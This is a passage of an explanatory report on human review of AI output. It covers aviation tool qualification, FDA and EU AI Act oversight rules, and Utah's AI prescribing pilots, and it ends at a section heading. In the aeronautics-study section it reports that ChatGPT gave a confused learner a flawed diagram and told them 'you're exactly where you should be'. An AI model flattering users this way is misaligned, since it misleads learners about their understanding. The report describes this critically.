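Even a conventional tool may need requalifying after each release that changes what it can do, according to *ESBMC*. Suppose that qualifying a model takes 2,000 hours and reviewing a test by hand takes 12 minutes. Qualification then takes as long as reviewing 10,000 tests. If the provider replaces the model every three months, qualification saves time only if the company generates more than 10,000 tests in each three-month period.

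Companies could try to qualify something narrower, such as one frozen model that writes one kind of test in a fixed format. TQL-5 makes this more plausible because it requires evidence that the tool meets its stated requirements in use, but not evidence of how it was built. A more promising approach may be to let an unqualified model write the draft and qualify a conventional program that checks it. The checker has a narrower job and gives the same result for the same input, and the company can keep it when the model changes.

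### What EASA and the FAA have said about AI

EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI tools in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026. It said that tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. Otherwise, a company that relies on an output in safety-related work should qualify the tool to a level that reflects the risk. The principle would cover tools used by any organisation that the regulators approve, not only those that make flight software. Medicine has a comparable test, based on whether a professional can review the advice.

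The paper was a contribution to discussion and has no legal force. EASA's more detailed AI rules were also still proposals at the time.

| Document | Date | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 20-115D, which accepts DO-178C and DO-330 | 2017 | In force, as one acceptable way to comply |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | In force, with obligations taking effect in stages |
| NPA 2025-07, detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | November 2025 | Proposed |
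| AI concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance |

According to EASA, NPA 2025-07 responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and should eventually make it easier to use AI in other parts of aviation. The June concept paper adds guidance on systems that work with little or no human involvement and on further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) accepted comments on the paper until 12 August.

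EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by the human's role. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, and at Level 2, it takes some decisions or actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. A model that drafts tests for an engineer to review seems closest to Level 1. Because the levels describe how people and AI share the work, they don't measure how well the AI performs.

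The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out an approach that Brooker and Hughes describe as incremental and led by assurance, meaning that evidence of safety comes before wider use. The roadmap is a plan, and anyone in the US who uses a language model to help write flight software is still bound by the DO-178C requirement to check the output or qualify the tool. The FAA has also worked with the research organisation MITRE on ALUE, a set of tests for how well models understand aviation language.

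*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) points out that most such tests consist of questions. It instead has models carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, and checks the final result and whether each action was safe.

### Models that engineers trust only within a tested range

Engineers already rely on mathematical models that they know are wrong in some conditions. They compare a model's results with measurements, record the range over which the two agree, and consider the model valid only within that range. They treat any result outside it as a guess.

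In thin-airfoil theory, for example, the lift coefficient (a standard measure of lift) of a symmetrical wing section is 2π times the angle, in radians, between the wing and the oncoming air. At 5 degrees this gives about 0.55, close to wind-tunnel measurements. At 20 degrees it gives 2.2, but by then a typical section has stalled, so the air no longer follows its upper surface and it produces far less lift. Nothing in the formula indicates this. An engineer knows where to stop using it because she knows its assumptions and has seen the measurements.

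A novice who gets the formula from a chatbot may not learn its assumptions. In *Evaluating Generative AI-Assisted Studying in an Undergraduate Aeronautics Course*, Coder, Coder and Maughmer (2026) had a scientifically trained non-expert study this theory with ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) over about 175 exchanges. Two aerospace engineering professors then examined the results. ChatGPT gave the final formula without the derivation, where the assumptions appear, and told the learner that students only needed to recognise, interpret and apply such results. When the learner was confused about another part of the theory, ChatGPT drew a diagram with several errors and added that if it now made sense, "you're exactly where you should be." The study covered one learner and one topic, so it can't show how often students get such advice.

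### A confidence figure for each answer

An aerospace engineer has proposed that AI answers should come with something like a tested range. Each answer would get three scores:

- **Coverage:** how much the model's training data contained about the topic.
- **Closeness:** whether the question lies within the range of cases in the training data, and how near it is to one of them.
- **Stability:** whether the answer stays the same when the user rewords the question or the model runs again.

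The engineer multiplies the three scores to get an overall confidence. For a person who lists some symptoms and asks whether they have Lyme disease, the engineer suggests 95 percent for coverage, because there is plenty of text about the disease. Closeness gets 25 percent, because this set of symptoms may match no known case, and stability gets 50 percent. Overall confidence is therefore 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.50, or about 12 percent. A question about the right wire for a 20-amp circuit gets 95 percent on all three, or about 86 percent overall. The engineer would then weigh the confidence against the harm a wrong answer could do, much as in the threshold rule.

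The engineer chose these values for illustration and acknowledges that the three factors depend on one another, but multiplying them is correct only if they are independent. A topic with plenty of training data will probably also have more similar cases and more stable answers, so multiplying the scores may count one weakness three times. If the scores are the probabilities of three conditions that must all hold, the true figure for the Lyme question could be from 0 to 25 percent, depending on how the conditions overlap. For the wire question, the range is only 85 to 95 percent. The assumption of independence therefore matters most for doubtful answers, where the user most needs a reliable figure.

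If 95 percent is the highest score for each factor, the scale also limits every answer to 86 percent overall, however well established it is. Under the threshold rule, a user could then never act on an unchecked answer if a mistake would do more than about six times as much harm as a right answer would do good. Allowing higher scores would easily fix this, but those scores would need supporting evidence.

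Stability is the easiest factor for a user to test. If a model gives two different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of Yang and Wang's 25 harder problems at least once in three runs, but only 16 every time, so repeating the question would have revealed many of its errors. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Pre-Flight*, models largely agreed on a wrong answer about where ground crews must put safety cones, so a score based on stability would have been high. Their answer matched common practice but contradicted the manual.

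Users generally can't measure coverage or closeness, because companies rarely reveal what is in their training data. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two questions. An angle of 20 degrees is outside a range that ends at 12, but there is no such scale for a set of symptoms.

The best way to test the proposal would be to compare its scores with measured results, as engineers do with any other model. Researchers could score several hundred answers to one kind of question, have experts mark them, and count how many of the answers scored near 12 percent were right. If 40 percent were right, they could correct the scale. The corrected scale would hold only within its tested range, which is that model and that kind of question. Even uncorrected scores might be useful if lower scores reliably went with more errors, because engineers could then check the most doubtful answers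 first.

### When checking becomes a formality

A company may use an unqualified tool if it verifies the output. The weakness of this rule is that a model can produce plausible work much faster than anyone can read it, and a signed review form doesn't show how long the reviewer spent.

Suppose an engineer can properly review 40 tests in an eight-hour day, at 12 minutes each, and catches 90 percent of the faulty ones. If 5 percent are faulty, she misses about one every five days. Now a model drafts 400 tests a day, and she has 72 seconds for each. If 5 percent are still faulty and she catches only 30 percent of them, she misses 14 a day. In both cases, the records show that she reviewed every test. These numbers are invented, but pilots missed more failures when they were busy, which suggests that the danger is real.

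Checks can also fail because they test the wrong thing. In *PhysDesignBench*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design devices that control light on a chip. GPT-6 Astra's designs passed the required checks on all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two met their performance targets. The checks, which could number about 50 for one circuit, covered things such as geometry, electrical connections and operating limits. A reviewer who relied on them alone would have approved 14 designs that did not work well enough. The study is in optics, not aerospace, but reviewers in any field could make the same mistake. Momeni and colleagues found the shortfall by measuring each design's performance in a separate simulation that the agents could not alter.

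Aviation has some protection against this. DO-178C requires companies to run the tests and measure how much of the code they exercise. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must also do much of the verification. The self-comparing temperature test would still get past the test run and the coverage measurement, so a good deal depends on the reviewer. EASA says that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic.

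A company can measure this by secretly adding 20 faulty tests to the pile. If the engineer finds 18, her error detection rate is about 90 percent, though with so few tests it could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. The company can also check the tests themselves by planting errors in a copy of the flight software and discarding any test that never fails. That would catch the self-comparing test automatically and leave the engineer more time for mistakes that only a person who understands the requirement can see.

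A second language model could help sort the drafts, but if it makes the same mistakes as the first, its check is not independent verification. If the engineer catches a smaller share of the planted faults when she reviews more than 40 tests a day, the company should give her no more than 40, however many the model can write.

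## Medical device and AI law: can the professional review the advice?

Aviation rules require somebody to check the output of an unqualified tool. US medical law has a looser version of this requirement. Software that advises doctors can fall outside medical device regulation if it lets a doctor review the reasons for its advice, even if the doctor never does.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain software from the legal definition of a device, including some clinical decision support software, which helps people make decisions about a patient's care.

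### The four conditions

To qualify, the software has to meet all four of the conditions in the statute, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
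3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a particular patient.

The first two conditions concern the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. A photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if someone took it for another reason. A tool that judges moles from photographs is therefore a device, while a system like CORA, which answers written questions from guidelines, could meet the conditions.

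"Health professional" covers anyone with a licence to provide care, including nurses, dentists, pharmacists and clinical social workers, so a user can count as a professional and still be close to a novice on the question they are asking.

As in aviation's rule, none of the conditions sets a minimum accuracy.

### The guidance of January 2026

The FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The only listed correction removed a reference to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. In September, the FDA still listed the January version as final. The guidance explains how the FDA reads the statute but is not binding, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

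The new version is less strict about tools that give one answer instead of a list. The FDA still reads the third condition as covering only tools that give a professional options to consider, so a tool that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The tool is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

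Deciding whether only one option is appropriate is a medical judgement, and the tool may get it wrong. If it does, a doctor who sees a single recommendation has no sign that there were others. Lists can also mislead doctors. The radiologists studied by Spitzer and colleagues often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list.

### What the doctor should be able to see

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they developed the method, what data they relied on and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details and flag anything missing or unexpected in the record. The FDA warns against information overload and suggests putting the most important facts first.

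In one of the FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinics. But the doctor can't see which facts from the patient's record the tool used, which of them mattered most, or whether the cases included enough women like her patient. The FDA concludes that she can't independently review the advice, so the tool is a medical device.

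A language model could easily fail for the same reasons. A company that builds a tool on another company's model may not know what was in the training data, and the tool may not have based its answer on the sources it cites. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, had already asked whether the output of decision support software could be explained in terms a doctor can understand. A doctor can much more easily review a tool that matches a patient's details to a guideline with a stated date, because she can repeat the match herself.

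The FDA says automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because there is too little time to consider other information. It therefore holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth condition. For other software, it says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether the software meets the condition.

### One antibiotic tool in two settings

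The FDA does not intend to regulate tools such as one that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. Suppose a woman has a bladder infection, and her allergies and a recent failed treatment rule out the usual alternatives, so the tool suggests nitrofurantoin. It shows the guideline passage and the facts it used, and notes that her record contains no recent kidney test. Her doctor knows that nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for patients with poor kidney function, so she orders the test before prescribing anything.

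Now suppose the infection has spread to the woman's blood. She arrives at an emergency department confused and with low blood pressure, and the doctor needs to choose an intravenous antibiotic at once. If the developer intends the tool for this use, it is a device, because the FDA considers the doctor "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" for the advice. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device for the same reason.

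The tool may be equally accurate and show the same sources in an emergency as in a routine appointment, but the doctor has less time to read them in an emergency, so she probably catches fewer errors. It is sensible to draw a line between the two settings, but the line depends on the use the developer intended, and a doctor can open a tool meant for routine appointments during an emergency. Routine appointments can be rushed too. If a proper review takes four minutes and the doctor gets 15 suggestions a day, she needs an hour a day for review.

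### When the user is a patient

If the developer offered the same tool to patients, it would fail the third condition, which requires a health professional. The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Adding sources wouldn't change that, even if the patient had plenty of time to read them. The rule makes sense in the example because the woman could read the guideline passage and still not know why the missing kidney test mattered.

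The guidance says little about how the FDA will treat such tools and refers readers to the agency's other policies. Under some of these, the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for certain lower-risk software. It has also kept its policy of not regulating low-risk general wellness products, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026).

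Consumer chatbots are largely outside this system. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots. This is probably because the legal definition of a device depends on its intended purpose. The FDA does not treat activity monitors as medical devices, for example, if nobody intends or markets them for a medical purpose. The maker of a general chatbot can similarly say that it did not build the product to diagnose disease, even if millions of people use it for that.

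A company that builds a careful antibiotic adviser for patients, backed by sources and clinical studies, must comply with the device rules, yet a general chatbot can answer the same patient's question without any of this. As written, the rules are strictest for the users who are least able to check an answer, but they don't cover the tools that many of those users choose.

Products sold specifically for health are harder to classify. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions count as devices. When MedTech Dive published its article, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative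 AI.

The paper proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that tools for patients may need tighter controls, because people with little medical knowledge are worse at recognising errors. The rules would then take into account how often users catch errors. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper changes no policy and is not even draft guidance. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

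### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the US, a tool can be exempt from regulation if a professional is able to review its advice. The EU's AI Act instead makes human oversight one of the requirements for systems it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, or stop the system. Developers must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human decision. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority.

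A medical tool can be high-risk in two ways. First, it may be AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the antibiotic tool would probably be covered even in a routine appointment. Second, its use may be on a list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding which emergency patients need care first. A general chatbot that its maker does not intend for medical use can fall outside both categories, much as in the US.

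None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| High-risk system | Medical example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the list of sensitive uses | Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Diagnostic software that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

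The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The coverage of medical tools could also change, because the EU is revising its medical device law. A parliamentary committee has largely kept the European Commission's December 2025 proposal, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

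### Whether people who can review advice do so

The US exemption and Article 14 both assume that a professional who can review advice usually will, and separately, that she will catch its errors. Suppose a doctor catches 90 percent of a tool's wrong answers when she reviews them properly, and accepts them all when she doesn't. If she reviews only three in ten answers, she catches 27 percent of the wrong ones. With a tool that is right 90 percent of the time, she then accepts about seven wrong answers in every hundred, instead of the one she would accept if she reviewed them all.

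The FDA's disclosures could raise the first number, because they give her something to check, but they do little to raise the second. A developer can meet the fourth condition with an explanation that hardly anyone opens, as long as a professional could have used it.

Doctors who review an AI answer can still miss its errors, and planted errors still misled the trained doctors in Lahore. This also casts doubt on the idea that people need to be aware of automation bias. Awareness is easy to document with a training certificate or an on-screen warning, but neither shows that doctors catch more errors.

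The two laws are still useful because they secure conditions that oversight needs. A doctor can't check advice if she can't see its basis, and she can't reject it if the software won't let her. But a regulator would have to observe users to find out whether oversight works.

### The case for lighter rules

Keeping a useful tool from patients can also do harm, especially if they would otherwise get no treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that generative AI could make diagnosis more accurate and improve access to care in underserved communities. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to good tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, which would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument doesn't depend on their interests.

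Critics also objected to the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, on legal grounds. They said it added conditions that Congress had not put in the statute's exemption, and that it held back innovation. According to Covington (2026), these critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. A letter to the FDA published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024) includes questions about what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias and whether any reports of patient harm involved it.

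That was a fair question at the time. Even the 2026 guidance cites only one source for its statement about urgency, a 2004 conference paper on aeronautics. But randomised trials have since largely answered the first part. The second part is a poor test, because doctors can't report wrong advice that they followed without noticing it was wrong.

The FDA's commissioner said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency made them without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. In Europe, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem.

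Some companies want clear rules more than lenient ones. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it will require, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig."

### The case for testing real users before release

The Oxford trial led Bean and colleagues to recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before release. The proposal in the FDA's discussion paper would partly meet that recommendation. As quoted by RAPS, it calls for evaluating "the final user-facing device", as people would use it, and not just the underlying model. The evaluation would combine benchmark tests with some confirmation in clinical use. But a test of the finished product can leave out its users, for example if researchers type in complete descriptions of each case and mark the answers themselves.

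The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It already runs a pilot in which companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation, and Utah has pilots too. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose.

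Monitoring is valuable because no trial can cover every kind of patient, but it can be badly misleading if it relies on users to report errors. Suppose people use a tool a million times and it gives 50,000 wrong answers, an error rate of 5 percent. If novices notice one in ten of these errors and report one in 20 of those they notice, the regulator gets 250 reports and might think the tool is wrong once in 4,000 uses. Experts who noticed nine in ten and reported at the same rate would send 2,250 reports, so the tool would look nine times as dangerous when experts used it, even though they are the safest users.

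A trial with planted errors avoids this problem, and it needn't be large. If 50 doctors each face three wrong recommendations, there are 150 chances to catch an error. If they catch half, the true rate is probably between about 42 and 58 percent, though the range is somewhat wider because each doctor's answers are related. That is precise enough to distinguish a tool whose errors doctors usually catch from one whose errors they usually miss. The trial would have to include routine cases and ordinary time pressure, since doctors who expect errors will look harder for them.

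As with tool qualification in aviation, a result for one model may not apply to its replacement. A company could reduce testing by repeating the full trial only after major changes and running a smaller check after minor ones, but somebody has to decide which changes are major.

People also disagree about who should do the testing. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. Companies are best placed to evaluate the model, but they can't easily see how rushed the doctors in a particular clinic are or whether those doctors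 open the sources. Owens divides the work, with vendors responsible for keeping their products reliable and hospitals for vetting them and using them responsibly. No hospital vets consumer chatbots or takes responsibility for how they are used. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

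## Care where nobody present can check the AI: astronauts and Utah's prescribing pilots

A crew on its way to Mars can't visit a hospital, and a patient in rural Utah may face a long drive and wait to see a doctor. An imperfect answer may be the best one available to them, and acting on unchecked advice is easier to justify when doing nothing is also dangerous, as it often was in the cases that Wu and colleagues used.

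Whether the argument holds depends on what would happen without the tool and how much harm its mistakes do. The first is easy to misjudge, because a tool meant for people without a doctor will also attract people who have one.

Suppose 1,000 patients use an AI to renew a prescription. If the AI weren't available, 100 of them would go without their medicine, and five of those would be seriously harmed. The other 900 would see a doctor, and doctors' mistakes seriously harm one patient in 1,000, so about one of the 900. The AI's mistakes seriously harm two in 1,000. The AI therefore reduces the number of people seriously harmed from about six to two, even though its mistakes harm patients twice as often as doctors' mistakes do. But if only ten of the 1,000 would have gone without their medicine, about 1.5 people would be seriously harmed without the AI and two with it. With these invented numbers,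 the AI reduces serious harm only if more than about 2 percent of its users would otherwise go without their medicine.

### A medical assistant for crews far from Earth

For a crew near Mars, a radio message and its reply can take up to 45 minutes, according to Space.com's *NASA and Google test AI medical assistant for astronaut missions*. A doctor on Earth who asked ten questions one at a time could wait up to seven and a half hours for all the answers. The crew also can't return to Earth quickly. A crew on the Moon has less need for an AI medical assistant, because the delay is under three seconds and they can talk to a doctor whenever the radio link works.

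Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, described a prototype called the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant (CMO-DA). It would help the crew member in charge of medical care, who may not be a doctor, diagnose and treat illness when the crew is out of contact with Earth. Kelly, a Google vice president, wrote that early results "showed promise for reliable diagnoses" and that Google and NASA were working with doctors to test and refine the tool.

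The numbers come from *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision*, a set of slides that Nelson, Al and colleagues presented in June 2025. The slides don't mention Google or CMO-DA, but they describe the same kind of test, and press reports attributed the same scores to CMO-DA. The researchers built a chatbot on Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that is now well out of date. It took a medical history, covered the physical examination, suggested possible diagnoses and proposed a plan of care. Three doctors, one of them also an astronaut, gave it 74 percent on a case of flank pain, 80 percent on one of ear pain and 88 percent on an ankle injury.

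Each of these figures comes from a single case, so press reports were wrong to call them diagnostic accuracy, which is the share of patients whose illness the tool identified correctly. In an objective structured clinical examination, a practical exam used in medical schools, examiners give points for each thing a candidate should do. Suppose a case is worth 50 points, five of them for the diagnosis. A candidate who gets only the diagnosis wrong scores 90 percent, while one who gets it right but loses 13 points for questions he forgot to ask scores 74 percent.

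Some of the missing points may also matter much more than others. Flank pain often comes from a kidney stone, and a stone that blocks an infected kidney is an emergency. A tool that didn't ask about fever, a sign of infection, might lose only one point.

The three doctors' scores tended to rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.9996. That doesn't show that the doctors gave similar scores, because two examiners' scores can correlate perfectly even if one always gives 20 points less than the other.

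The larger gap in the evidence is that no astronauts took part. Nelson and colleagues tested the tool on its own, and the Oxford trial found a very large difference between how AI tools did alone and how members of the public did using them. Astronauts would probably do better than the public, since they train for years and could practise with the tool before launch. But the medical officer might be the patient, or might be typing while a colleague struggles to breathe. Nelson and colleagues listed "Prompt is EVERYthing" among their lessons, so a hurried description could produce much worse advice.

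The tool matters most for problems that can't wait 45 minutes, but it did best on the ankle injury, which is probably the case that could most easily wait. A more useful test would put medical officers in a simulator with messages to Earth delayed by 45 minutes, and give half of them the AI and the other half the usual manuals. The second group would show how well a crew does without the tool.

### Utah's two prescribing pilots

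In 2024 Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily waive state rules so a company can test an AI product. One such company is Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. The 12-month agreement dates from October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

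A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up her latest prescription, then asks her whether the medicine is working and whether she has any side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness or laboratory tests to report. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy if it fits the guidelines, and passes her to a doctor if the case is complicated or the information conflicts. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

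Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further by letting an AI issue first prescriptions to adults with acne that isn't severe. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose among pre-approved treatment plans, all of them topical (applied to the skin). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, for Becker's Hospital Review, that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

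Both companies must start with close supervision by doctors, which then loosens in stages.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | Weekly |

The figure for Nolla's second stage comes from Becker's. ASCO AI in Oncology says that stage covers 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600.

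### What a run of cases without errors can show

Suppose that reviewers find no errors in the first n cases. If the AI's true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of this is (1 − e) to the power n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − e) = −3.0. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate, is about 3/n.

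With no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 3 percent, and with none in 500 it could be as high as 0.6 percent. For Doctronic, it could be as high as 1.2 percent after 250 patients without an error and 0.24 percent after 1,250. So Nolla's AI could get through its first stage without an error, begin prescribing without prior approval, and still make a mistake in as many as three in every 100 prescriptions. That may be acceptable for mild acne, where most mistakes cause irritation or a few wasted weeks. For a drug that prevents strokes, even an error rate of 0.24 percent, or about one in 400, could be too high.

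The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the bound rises to 3/(dn). If they caught half, the upper bound after 500 cases would be 1.2 percent. If they caught 15.8 percent, as the junior clinicians Ashoo described did, it would be 3.8 percent, which is worse than the bound after 100 cases with perfect reviewers. A doctor who sees the AI's decision before making her own may also be inclined to agree with it. If she sees only the answers the AI collected, she can't know about a symptom it didn't ask about.

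Reviewers will probably disagree with the AI sometimes. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its treatment recommendations in real cases. At 96 percent, a reviewer would disagree about four times in the first 100 patients and 20 times in the first 500. In some of these cases either treatment would do, so somebody has to decide which disagreements are errors and how serious they are. One serious error among 500 patients would raise the upper bound for serious errors from 0.6 to about 0.9 percent.

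Doctronic grades disagreements between doctors and its AI on a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, none of those it had reported rated higher than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the progress report on the Utah Department of Commerce's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the agreement's plan for reviewing cases doesn't give the figures the AI has to reach on each stage's measures, such as how often doctors agree with it. This lets the state use its judgement, but nobody outside can tell in advance what result would stop the pilot.

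The last stage is much less sensitive to rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A 5 percent sample contains 500 renewals and has only a 39 percent chance of including at least one of the ten dangerous ones. Reaching a 95 percent chance would take six months of sampling, and by then about 60 dangerous renewals would have gone out. Reviewers could do better by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm. The count of error-free cases should also restart whenever a company changes the model, just as a new version of a qualified tool may need requalifying.

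### Short drug lists and rare harms

A list of permitted drugs limits how much harm the AI can do. Nolla's system can prescribe only a few creams and gels, so even when it makes a mistake, it can't invent a treatment or prescribe isotretinoin, a strong oral acne drug that causes severe birth defects. The remaining danger is mostly that it will miss something, such as that a rash isn't acne or that a patient shouldn't use one of the permitted treatments.

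An overall error rate can hide such cases. Some topical acne drugs, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable in pregnancy. If one of these were on Nolla's list and 2 percent of its patients were pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten pregnant women. Even if the AI handled all ten correctly, its true error rate for pregnant women could be as high as 26 percent.

Doctronic's list is much broader. Its 192 entries include vitamin E and melatonin, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm. It leaves out insulin and the older blood thinner warfarin, whose doses need frequent adjustment. It includes ketorolac, a painkiller whose tablets should not be taken for more than five days, although the entry may refer to eye drops. The AI would have to avoid issuing a 30-day renewal for the tablets.

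Both kinds of error can cause serious harm with apixaban, a blood thinner. A patient whose kidneys have got worse may need a lower dose, and renewing the old one could cause serious bleeding. Refusing the renewal could leave her without protection against a stroke. If 2 percent of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients take apixaban, the reviewers will see 25 apixaban cases. Even if they find no errors in those cases, the true error rate for the drug could be as high as about 11 percent.

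Pharmacists provide another check. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell them which renewals came from the AI, and they can refer any of those renewals to one of the company's doctors. A pharmacist may notice a dangerous combination of drugs but usually can't tell that a blood test is overdue or that the patient has started fainting.

### Who answers for mistakes

Patients can sue a doctor who renews a prescription carelessly, and neither pilot removes their right to seek compensation from the company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also bars Nolla from advertising the pilot as an endorsement by the state. Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against the state office that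 arise from its work.

This is more protection than users of a general chatbot have, but some legal questions remain open. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to Utah's medical board in June that liability for AI renewals was still unresolved. For example, it is unclear how a court would divide the blame between a company and a doctor who approved a bad renewal in the first stage. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so it is also unclear whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

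Utah is now drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, which the state published on 24 November for the legislature's 2027 session. A company whose system practises medicine would be accountable as a healthcare provider is, with no protection from malpractice claims. The draft distinguishes systems that wait for a licensed provider's decision, systems that act under an approved protocol and are reviewed afterwards, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". A review is meaningful only if the provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By that standard, neither pilot would have meaningful review after its first stage.

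### The dispute over Doctronic

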